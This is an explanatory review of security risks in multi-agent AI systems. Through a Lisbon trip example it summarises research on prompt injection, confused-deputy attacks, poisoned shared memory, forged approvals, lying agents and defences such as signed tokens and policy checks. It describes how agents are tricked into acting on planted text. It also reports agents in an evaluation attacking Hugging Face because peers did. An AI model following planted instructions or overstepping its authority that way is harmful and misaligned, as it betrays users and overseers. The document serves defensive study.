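# Security risks when AI agents delegate work and share data

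## How AI agents delegate and share data, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and plans again. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents can affect what the others do or know. Commonly, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, its sub-agents. The system may be insecure even if each agent behaves well on its own, because agents pass one another facts, private data and permission to act, and any of these can reach the wrong recipient.

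*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines such systems broadly. It counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including direct messages and folders that both agents can edit. It also counts two running copies of the same model as two agents, because each has its own context.

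Developers split work among agents because one model can handle only a limited amount of text and because several small specialists cost less, according to *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026).

### A trip to Lisbon

The A2A Project's *What is A2A?*, an introduction to a protocol for connecting agents, describes a user who asks an assistant to plan an international trip. The assistant calls on separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. A simpler version with three agents is enough to show the handovers. It has an orchestrator, a research agent and a booking agent, which all read and write notes in a shared memory.

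Suppose a user wants to spend four days in Lisbon and needs a hotel near a dialysis clinic. She tells her assistant, the orchestrator, which already has access to her passport details and a payment card. She has now given an agent both information and authority.

The orchestrator sends the research agent a message with the dates, the budget and the part of town. It passes on only information. The research agent can browse the web but cannot make payments. It reads airline pages, hotel listings and reviews, nearly all written by strangers.

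The research agent then saves a shortlist to the shared memory. Unlike a message, this stored state remains after the research agent has finished, and the orchestrator may use it again next year when the user plans another holiday. In the business systems that Adimulam and colleagues describe, the orchestration layer keeps two such stores, one for the progress of the work and one for background knowledge.

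The orchestrator reads the shortlist, picks a flight and a hotel, and tells the booking agent to buy them with the user's card, again passing on the user's authority. The booking agent looks up the details in the shared memory and relies on research it did not check. It sends the passport number and card details outside the user's system, to the hotel's website or an agent that the hotel runs.

Many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to tools, such as the research agent to an airline's search service. MCP's software kits have passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Agents use another protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), to find one another, delegate tasks and return results across companies and software frameworks.

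A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without showing each other their memory or tools. This protects the hotel's business secrets, but it also means the user's orchestrator can't see what the hotel's agent read before it answered.

It is hard to know how many organisations run systems like this. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside programming, where coding tools start worker agents for sub-tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), published the same month, reports that A2A is in production in finance, in supply chains and on phones, where Huawei's assistant Celia hands long tasks to agents inside apps. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an incentive to stress its uptake. Reid and colleagues also observe that agents working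 for different people in one firm may interact without anyone planning it, through shared documents, calendars and code.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. For example, one of the hotel listings might contain hidden text addressed to any AI that reads it, and the research agent might do what the text says. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides an instruction in his CV telling the model to approve him.

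Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives both as one stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process enforces a boundary between the user's instructions and a stranger's. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should focus on limiting what it can do.

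He would class it instead as a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks certain privileges tricks a program that has them into using them for him. An attacker gains little by fooling only the trip's research agent, which cannot pay for anything. But if the note in the shared memory repeats the planted instruction, the booking agent, which can pay, may treat it as the research agent's finding and spend the user's money for the attacker. Researchers use the term control-flow hijacking for attacks like this, in which an attacker's content reaches a privileged tool through trusted handovers.

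David C relays a simple rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is easy enough to apply to one agent. It is harder to apply with three, because the booking agent reads another agent's note and can lower its privileges only if the note includes its provenance, a record of where the contents came from and what happened to them on the way.

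Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on its model Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also reports a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. David C's advice about limiting damage still applies, because a 2% success rate is worthwhile for an attacker who can plant text on many pages. Attackers can also plant a false price or an invented review, which contains no instruction for the model to refuse.

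### Epistemic integrity, data fencing and delegation tracking

An invented review that reaches the booking agent damages epistemic integrity, the property that agents' joint beliefs (the statements they store and act on) rest on sound and sufficiently independent evidence. Independence matters because agents can agree without having more evidence. This happens if the orchestrator asks another agent to check the hotel and that agent reads the same note in the shared memory.

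Data fencing means keeping each agent's data from reaching agents or outside parties that aren't entitled to it. The research agent needs to know which part of Lisbon to search, but the hotel doesn't need to know about the dialysis. Even without an attacker, an orchestrator can leak data by pasting the user's whole request into every message.

Delegation tracking means recording and enforcing who gave which authority to whom, for what purpose and for how long. Suppose a user asks for a trip, an orchestrator chooses a business-class flight and a booking agent pays for it. Unless each handover left a record, nobody may be able to say who approved the fare. Reid and colleagues distinguish attribution, which assigns causal responsibility for an outcome, from authorisation, which ensures that each agent acts on a mandate. An agent that creates other agents should generally pass on only a subset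 of its own permissions, in line with the rule of attenuation, under which authority must never grow at a handover.

These three names are loose. Researchers more often use the terms decision integrity, isolation or information-flow control (labelling data and letting it move only where the labels permit), and authorisation. These terms don't match the three names exactly. For instance, decision integrity protects a group's choice, while epistemic integrity also covers a false note that no agent has acted on yet.

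### Where attacks enter and where they end up

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), a survey from Johns Hopkins University, organises 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems by the stages of an attack, from entry to consequence. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a standard label for surveys in computer security.) The survey covers only systems with at least two separately addressable participants, which excludes a single agent that drafts, criticises and corrects its own plan.

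An attacker can occupy one of four positions. An outsider controls content or services that the system reads, like the author of the hotel listing. A user-level attacker uses the ordinary interface, as a customer of a travel assistant might. A member attacker controls one or more of the participating agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls a shared component, such as the orchestrator or the memory store. Position does not fully determine what an attacker can do, since two attackers who each control one agent may differ in whether they can alter messages, memory or permissions.

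The attack moves from its starting place through one or more of six points of interaction. The first is where something enters the system, as when the research agent opens a web page. The second is where one agent sends a message to another. The third is where an agent stores information that later affects another agent. The fourth is where authority is transferred or an agent uses it. The fifth is where several agents' outputs become one decision, as when three reviewing agents vote on a hotel. The sixth is the system's own monitoring, where a supervisor could block a payment or withdraw a permission.

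Yang and colleagues group the results into seven kinds of system-level failure, which the trip can illustrate:

| Failure | How it might look in the trip |
|---|---|
| Influence escapes the agent through which it entered | A planted line in a hotel listing ends up steering the booking agent |
| Agents lose their independence | Two agents that should check each other coordinate in secret, or rely on the same false page |
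| A group decision goes wrong | One dishonest reviewer swings the vote on a hotel |
| The goal moves beyond what the user allowed | A search for a cheap trip becomes a search for rooms in one hotel chain |
| Private information reaches the wrong party | The hotel learns about the dialysis |
| Authority outruns its purpose | Permission to buy one flight pays for something else |
| One agent's trouble blocks the rest | Agents keep each other busy with requests and nobody books anything |

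Lost independence and corrupted group decisions fall under epistemic integrity, leaked information under data fencing, and misused authority under delegation tracking. Escaped influence can contribute to problems in all three, while blocked service falls outside them. Yang and colleagues found much more evidence on spreading influence and manipulated groups than on redirected goals or blocked service. One failure can lead to the next, though they note that no single study demonstrates the whole chain.

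### Testing whether the interaction matters

An attack that succeeds against a group of agents might have succeeded just as well against a single agent. Yang and colleagues therefore propose removing the interaction between the agents and checking whether the harm persists, changes in size or disappears.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, varying the agents' roles, tools, lines of communication and memory while keeping the tasks and scoring fixed. The attacker was a malicious user who asked for something harmful. They mostly used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

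A harm is inherited if it stays much the same without the interaction between agents. For example, a single agent completed two of 44 harmful desktop-computer tasks (4.5%), and an orchestrator with two specialists also completed two. Such small counts are weak evidence that the rates are equal, but they illustrate what an inherited harm would look like.

An amplified harm already exists without interaction between agents, but interaction makes it worse. On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o alone completed 10, while an orchestrator with four specialists (for navigating, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking) completed 31. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75 to 45. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to the way the agent team splits up a harmful request. An instruction to click a button looks harmless in isolation, and no agent evaluates the whole task. The agent team also scored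 slightly higher on ordinary tasks (97.6% against 92.9%), so a developer who tested only for usefulness would have chosen the riskier design.

*HARP* (2026) reports that routing, aggregation and the final decision in a financial system can turn one specialist agent's small deviation into large harm. The experiments compare clean and disturbed runs of the same system, so they measure how far an error grows, but not whether a single agent would have done better.

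Other harms arise only when agents are used together. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) constructed cases in which one agent knows the name behind each customer number, another knows what each customer bought and a third holds insurance claims. Each answer is harmless by itself, but together they reveal that a customer called John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. No agent could leak this alone, because each holds only part of the information.

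Across 119 scenarios, defending agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning blocked as few as 31–39% of sensitive queries. When the defenders pooled their query histories and any one of them could veto a reply, they blocked 86–90%, and 66–70% of harmless inferences still succeeded. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so their leakage figures approximate a worst case.

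Structural harms, such as collusion or a rigged vote, concern a relation among agents, so it makes no sense to study them by removing the interaction. Yang and colleagues give an example with seven agents, three of them malicious. Classical theory about agreement among unreliable computers guarantees a sound result only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, which means at most two in a group of seven. To study such a case, a researcher has to keep the group and change something inside it, such as whether the malicious agents can communicate.

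Yang and colleagues warn that interaction can also lower risk. In the browser experiment, an orchestrator with a single executor completed 5 of the 100 harmful tasks, compared with 10 for the lone agent. Four specialists that talked directly, with no orchestrator, completed 7, perhaps because each saw the whole request and could refuse it. These gaps of three or five tasks may be due to chance, but the jump to 31 is much harder to explain by chance.

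The safer designs are not safer for other kinds of work. On code-writing tasks, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than the single agent's 9.4%, and a chain of four specialists reached 42.5%. The results also depend on the model. The newer GPT-5.4 did not exceed 3% on the browser tasks in any arrangement, so GPT-4o is a poor guide to the size of the effect in current systems. On desktop tasks, however, even strong models became more vulnerable under simple delegation.

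Few researchers compare a multi-agent system with a single agent. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works on evaluation and found 21 that study inherited or amplified harms, the two kinds that researchers can tell apart by also testing a single agent. Only six of the 21 include such a test. The other 15 show that an attack works on a multi-agent system, but not whether a single agent would have failed in the same way.

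## Experiments in which agents come to believe the wrong thing

Developers often try to make a multi-agent system more reliable by asking several agents the same question and taking the majority answer, or by having one agent check another's work. Both methods depend on the agents making different mistakes.

Suppose five agents each judge whether a Lisbon hotel is within walking distance of a clinic, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly three, four or five of them are right is

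10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

A majority vote among five agents that are each right 80% of the time is right 94% of the time, provided their errors are independent. But if all five copy one web page that is right 80% of the time, they are right or wrong together, so the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Unanimous agreement is also much weaker evidence when the agents share a source. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the start, a single agent's "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 that the answer is right. If five independent agents all answer "yes", the odds are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If all five copied the same page, the odds are still only 4 to 1. An orchestrator that receives only the five answers can't tell whether the agents were independent or copied the same page.

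Real agents' errors are partly correlated. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), estimates how many independent agents a group of n is equivalent to, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of about 0.68 between separate runs of the same model, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

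Mixing models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Weak models in the panel may explain part of that gap, but when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of all questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

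### True reports that lead to a false conclusion

Agents may also rely on the same source without any sign of it, because one attacker can post under many names. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an attacker could plant a false belief using only true statements. For example, one accurate review of a hotel might mention that it changed caterers in May, and another that two guests fell ill that month. Someone who read both might blame the caterer, even though neither review mentions a link.

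Hu and colleagues tried to make AI agents believe false or unverified rumours by showing them posts that annotators had marked as accurate. The rumours came from six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. A team of attacking agents chose and ordered the posts to suggest a causal link that did not exist, then published them through several fake accounts. For each rumour, five separate analyst agents that had no part in the attack read the feed and reported what had happened.

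Across 14 models, the analysts adopted the false conclusion in 74.4% of cases with proprietary models and 70.6% with open-weight ones. Claude 3 Haiku adopted it most often (91.5%) and Claude 4.5 Haiku least often (42.4%). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. In the Charlie Hebdo tests, the rate fell from 77.0% to 26.8% when a single model prepared the posts without the team, so the plausibility of the rumours alone does not explain why the analysts accepted them.

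Hu and colleagues then used the analysts' reports to reach a final decision, either by majority vote or through an AI judge that could also read the original posts. Both methods accepted the false conclusion more than 60% of the time, and the judge did only modestly better than the vote. The five-agent calculation would suggest this result, since all the analysts had read the same feed.

Telling two small open-weight models to reason step by step raised the attack's success by 3.1 and 4.7 points. These increases are small, but they fit Hu and colleagues' explanation that models try to connect scattered facts into a story.

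Checking each post for accuracy would not stop this attack, because each post is accurate. Hu and colleagues suggest tracing a conclusion back to its evidence and flagging any causal claim that no post supports. They did not test this or any other defence.

### One false witness

Early work on false beliefs in agent groups used models that are weak by current standards. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) put five agents in a group chat and altered the parameters of one so that it believed a false claim and argued for it with invented evidence. One such claim was that the baseball player Kenny Lofton played football. The agents ran on Vicuna 7B, LLaMA 3 8B or Gemma 7B.

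On one set of 1,000 facts, the four unaltered agents never gave the false answer when asked alone. After three rounds of chat, they gave it 38% to 51% of the time, depending on the model. On a second set, the range was 22% to 43%. A false statement persuaded Vicuna 47.7% of the time on its own and 87.1% of the time with invented evidence. The altered agents scored about the same as before on a general knowledge test, so screening only for ability would probably not have detected them.

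When agents stored the chat and looked it up after the conversation ended, they still gave the false answer to between 27% and 51% of the questions in the first set. Ju and colleagues proposed "guardian" agents that would check claims against outside sources, but left them for future work.

Two years later, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, found that much stronger models were still vulnerable. They used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 in 120 puzzles about an object that people move from place to place. Each of five agents saw some of the moves, and only by pooling what they saw could they work out where the object ended up. When every agent was honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one key witness lied, the figure fell to 14.2%. (Neither figure counts the key witness's own vote.)

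About half of the failed runs with a liar ended without a majority for any location. This may be reasonable, since an agent that hears two witnesses contradict each other can't always tell which one is lying. In the other half, a majority settled on the false location. Agents endorsed the liar's account in about 71% of their statements and the other key witness's true account in about 25%, although they referred to both about equally often.

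Yan and colleagues also separated the effect of the lie from the effect of losing a witness. With GPT-5.5, when the key witness left without giving any information, the other four agents still found the truth in 93 of 120 runs. When it made one false statement before leaving, the success rate was 46.7 percentage points lower. Honest agents kept repeating the false statement to one another after the liar had left. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning, so they might do better with more.

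### Trusting the name on the report

An orchestrator must also decide which sub-agent to rely on, and the list of available sub-agents may show which model each one runs. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that list is wrong.

In each of 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator could call on four sub-agents. One had a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction in a web page, and the other three worked for the user. Mao and colleagues varied the displayed model name, whether the model appeared to be a top or a cheaper one, and whether it appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own model family. They tested eight orchestrator models with three harnesses, the programs that run agents and pass messages between them. The 16 pairings of model and harness produced 27,826 valid runs.

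In one run, a user wanted to free up disk space with a cleaning tool that in fact deleted every cache directory. The sub-agents' family labels were swapped. The orchestrator let the sub-agent labelled as its own family run the tool, while the one actually from its family only inspected the script. Another sub-agent checked the result after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.

Reversing the family labels had its largest effect on which advice reached the orchestrator, and smaller effects on what it did next:

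| What happened | True family labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky sub-agent received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response governed what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Labels may not account for the whole difference, because the set of models behind the labels also changes in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print.

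Contradiction often came too late or had no effect. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response 72.0% of the time, averaged across the 16 pairings. This situation was uncommon; Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which a sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. More often, there was no contradiction at all. Even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, 48.8% of tasks contained no evidence against any response.

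The risk spread further in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the first action, and in 56.5% when it arrived afterwards.

### The one-third bound

Since 1980, computer scientists have studied how a group can agree when some members fail or lie, a problem called Byzantine fault tolerance. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the classical result that a group of N members, B of them faulty, can be sure of reaching agreement only if N is at least 3B + 1. The earlier example, with three malicious agents out of seven, exceeds this limit because tolerating three requires at least ten agents.

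A simple majority of honest members is not enough. Suppose that in a group of three, agent A tells B to book the hotel and tells C to wait. When B and C compare their orders, B can't tell whether A gave conflicting orders or C is misreporting what A said. A fourth member can break the tie.

This result guarantees that the honest agents will agree, but what they agree on can still be false. If they have all read the same false page, even a perfect protocol can lead them to agree on its claims.

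The theorem also doesn't determine how many members will be faulty. Engineers usually argue that the number will stay low because machines fail independently, but *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that this assumption is unsafe for language models. If seven agents each have a 10% chance of failing and fail independently, three or more will fail together, breaking the bound, about 2.6% of the time. If a shared weakness makes them all fail at once, the bound breaks 10% of the time.

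Membership can also change during a run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the classical model assumes a fixed, known number of faulty members, while an attack that spreads between agents keeps raising that number. Faulty agents that can start other agents can also push a group past the limit. Two faulty members out of seven are within it, but if each starts one faulty copy of itself, the group has four out of nine, which exceeds it. Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim based on the fraction of faulty members is incomplete unless the system also controls who joins and how much trust new agents inherit.

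Finally, the theorem guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that language models will follow it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 models to settle on one of the numbers that members had first proposed. Without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Adding faulty agents mostly stopped the groups from finishing and rarely made them settle on a bad number. With a travel assistant, this would more often leave a trip unbooked than lead to a wrong booking.

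Anand and Pappas tried a classical remedy on groups with 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B. Before each round, every honest agent discarded the highest and lowest proposals, removing as many from each end as there were faulty agents. In one set of ten trials with two faulty agents, agreement rose from 10% to 100%. The faulty agents in these tests pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. A subtler attacker could stay within the range of the honest agents' proposals. The method also needs answers that can be put in order, so it can't be used for choices such as which hotel to book.

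Both experiments used small models, so the failure rates say little about the strongest current systems.

### How easily harmful ideas spread

There is also evidence that some kinds of corruption are easy to stop. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one began with instructions to spread an idea. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the dominance of AI over humans. An automated search repeatedly reworded each idea to make it spread better.

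Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Ideas also spread less when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass them on to the rest.

In a second setting, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Some ideas survived ten handovers, but many changed. One that began as support for American dominance became a belief in the importance of Linux. Capability alone did not protect a model in this setting. GPT-5.4 was about as likely as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to accept ideas that included a request to carry out a specific action.

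The most effective defence was a short paragraph in an agent's standing instructions warning it about self-spreading ideas. This made agents almost totally immune, even when the researchers tried to refine ideas to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the idea from their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at activity on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found attempts to spread such ideas, but none that spread very successfully. They judge the risk real but currently limited.

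Warning agents about malicious peers may make them perform worse. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. There is also little reason to expect this warning to stop an ordinary false belief, such as a wrong hotel price, from spreading. Such a belief contains no instruction to spot, and agents repeat it because passing on information is their job.

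In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that the spread of misaligned ideas looks easy to mitigate at present. But he also describes a real incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation and reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. It's unclear how much the peers influenced them because, as Anderson notes, agents were unlikely to find a hidden message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat.

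### Remedies with measured effects

Mao and colleagues tested three defences against misleading labels, using Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. They hid the identities, proved to the orchestrator that the displayed identities were genuine, or required a check before any change to the user's files. In this table, each cell gives the scores for the harnesses OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi in that order, and lower is better:

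| Defence | Missed risks | Harm at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9, 25.7, 23.1 | 17.6, 16.7, 20.6 |
| Hide identities | 16.0, 19.5, 14.0 | 18.1, 14.4, 22.1 |
| Prove identities | 20.6, 26.6, 15.1 | 24.1, 16.9, 23.4 |
| Check before acting | 13.4, 32.0, 15.2 | 17.3, 17.7, 21.6 |

Hiding identities helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 scores across eight measures and three harnesses, but it lowered the final harm in only one harness. Proving a sub-agent's identity doesn't show that its advice is good, and doing so raised the final harm in all three harnesses. Mao and colleagues attribute this increase to the orchestrator giving a genuine label even more weight.

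Checking before acting worked much better in OpenCode than in OpenClaw, where it made six of the eight measures worse. OpenClaw returned fewer of the sub-agents' answers, so the orchestrator had less to check against. The check also raised the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

Tracing provenance reduced false agreement in Yan and colleagues' puzzles but did not lead the agents to the truth. The researchers added three observers that had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a false majority in 18 runs and a true one in 32, compared with 51 and 31 for the participants. When they joined the discussion, they went back to the original testimony partway through and rarely endorsed either account. False majorities across the whole group fell by 90%, but true ones fell too. Accepting fewer true majorities is worthwhile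 when a wrong decision does more harm than making no decision, as with a payment that can't be reversed.

Support for using different models is more mixed. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from a sub-agent from the same model family, but in only 3.3% when it came from another family. Anderson recommends monitors from a different family than the agents they watch, because copies of one model may fail together.

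Using models from different families does not make their errors independent. On one set of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even across companies and designs. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a similar pattern in financial trading, where models that never communicated still agreed on which way to bet. Developers who want independent checks therefore have to vary the evidence as well as the model. For instance, a second agent checking a hotel's details could phone the hotel instead of rereading its listing.

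## A four-agent pipeline with a poisoned shared memory

No defence against false beliefs is perfect, so developers also need controls that stop a deceived agent from doing damage. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested such controls on a four-agent system that manages a store of emails.

The Supervisor passes each task to the other three agents in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves documents and summarises them. The Validator reads the summary and decides whether to approve the task. The Executor carries out approved actions on 1,000 records from the published emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. The agents' shared memory is a record of the task that all four read and write. Only the Researcher and the Validator run on a language model, Gemma 4 31B. In the Lisbon trip, a Validator would check the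 research agent's shortlist before the booking agent paid.

Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and attacked the system in two ways.

The forged-approval attack replaced the Validator with a program that writes a false approval into the shared record. The paper calls this memory poisoning, though the term usually refers to a false note that a working agent reads and believes. The test shows what happens after an attacker has taken over the Validator. It doesn't measure how often a false entry would persuade a working Validator, because no model judged the entry.

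In the planted-document attack, the Researcher retrieves a document with a hidden claim that the task is already approved, along with an invented confidence score and source. The Validator still functions, but it receives only the Researcher's summary and has no indication that the source is compromised.

### Three controls on the Executor

Before the Executor acts, it checks for a signed token. The signature is a code computed from the token's contents and a secret key. The token names one task and the resources the task may touch, and it works only once. An attacker without the key therefore shouldn't be able to forge an approval, move it to another task or use it twice. The token can't stop an attacker who has the key, and it can't stop a Validator that makes an honest mistake, because the mistaken approval still carries a genuine signature.

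The Executor next runs a policy check, which looks up the proposed action and its resources in a list of what is allowed. The check never reads the retrieved documents, so a persuasive lie in one of them can't influence it. However, it can't catch mistakes in the list, and it lets through any permitted action, even one taken for a false reason. If the policy allows any Lisbon hotel under €150 a night, the booking agent can still book one far from the clinic.

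Finally, the Executor's tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can change only the test database and files. This confines the damage and lets the researchers see whether an attack changed any data. The sandbox does not check whether an action is right, and it helps less with actions like a hotel payment, which must reach a system outside the sandbox to work.

### Results against an attacker with the key

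Safin and colleagues ran all 60 tasks three times in each condition. Their judgment bypass rate (JBR) is the share of unsafe tasks under attack in which the attacker skipped the Validator's review or got the Validator to approve.

| Attack | Token and policy checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked | JBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
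| Planted document | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Planted document | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |

With both checks on, no forged approval led to an unsafe action. Safin and colleagues also tested each check separately against an attacker who held the signing key. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, while the token alone was no better than no protection because the attacker could sign the forged approval. This comparison used a single run of the 60 tasks.

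The paper set out to test progressively stronger attackers, but every attacker in the results had the key. The token should be much more useful against an attacker without the key, and the paper leaves that test for future work.

The 0% figure also depends on an unusually good policy. In the main tests, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the results. They then repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But that list agreed with all 60 labels, and the same group had written both. A complete list would be much harder to write for an assistant that plans holidays.

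Because the policy was already perfect, the Validator could only make things worse. The system completed every safe task when a forging program had replaced the Validator, but only about half of them when the real Validator read planted documents. The planted claims never persuaded it to approve an unsafe task. Instead, they made it suspicious of safe ones. (The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% is probably noise, since the checks can't make the Validator approve more tasks.)

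To reduce these false alarms, Safin and colleagues added an Observer, another call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval from the summary before the Validator reads it. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but JBR rose from 0% to 4.2%, or about one of the 24 unsafe tasks per run, and the policy check had to stop those. Safin and colleagues think the Validator had been rejecting tasks out of general suspicion and made a few real errors once it began to judge them on their merits. The planted claims were blatant, so a subtler one might get past both the Observer and the Validator.

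### A blocked action does not mean a sound belief

In the forged-approval test, JBR shows that the Validator was compromised in every trial and that only the policy check prevented the damage. If Safin and colleagues had measured only the final harm, the defences would have looked completely successful. The compromise matters if another agent reads the same false approval without a policy check of its own, or if someone later loosens the policy.

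JBR is not a full measure of epistemic integrity either. It was 100% by design in the forged-approval test, because the researchers had removed the Validator. It was 0% in the planted-document test, even though the Validator was wrong about half of the safe tasks. JBR counts only unsafe tasks, so it misses false beliefs that make an agent too cautious.

Signing the entries in the shared memory would not make them true. In *MemLineage* (2026), a proposed design for agent memory, each entry records its writer, the earlier entries it came from and a trust level, all covered by a signature. A reader can then confirm that the research agent wrote the note about the hotel and that nobody has altered it since. If the hotel's website gave a false location, the note is still false. *TRACE* (2026), another memory design, also notes that a provenance check can link a statement to its source but can't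 prove the source right.

False entries can appear without an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly reads a few records from its store, answers a question and saves the answer as a new record. None of the new false records was deliberate, yet the store could become 99% false. Labelling the agent's own records improved the results only when the label correlated with truth, which it did not in this experiment.

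### A test with six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that signing works much better in a larger system. The system analyses company filings with six agents: an orchestrator and one each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controls content that the agents read but not the agents themselves. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 injections for each of 14 attack routes and counted an attack as successful if the targeted agent did something outside its role.

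The paper tested four defences. The first signs each message and records who contributed to it. The second filters everything that enters or leaves an agent, checking its format, its length and whether it reads like an instruction. The third limits each agent to the tools its role needs, and the fourth monitors for unusual patterns of messages.

| Where the attack enters | Instructions to agents only | Best single defence | All four defences |
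|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 8.4% (filtering) | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool outputs | 43% | 9.5% (filtering) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 4.5% (monitoring) | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the table over the 14 routes gives the same 31.2% for the undefended system but about 3.2% for the defended one. They don't explain the difference, though either figure would be a large improvement.

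It is harder to understand why signing worked. Paul and Nandy say it worked because injected instructions can't forge a signature. That would stop an outsider from posing as an agent, but an agent that has been fooled by a web page can still put a valid signature on its own misleading message.

The test used a fixed set of injections on models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time, so a determined attacker's success rate may be higher than 4.2%.

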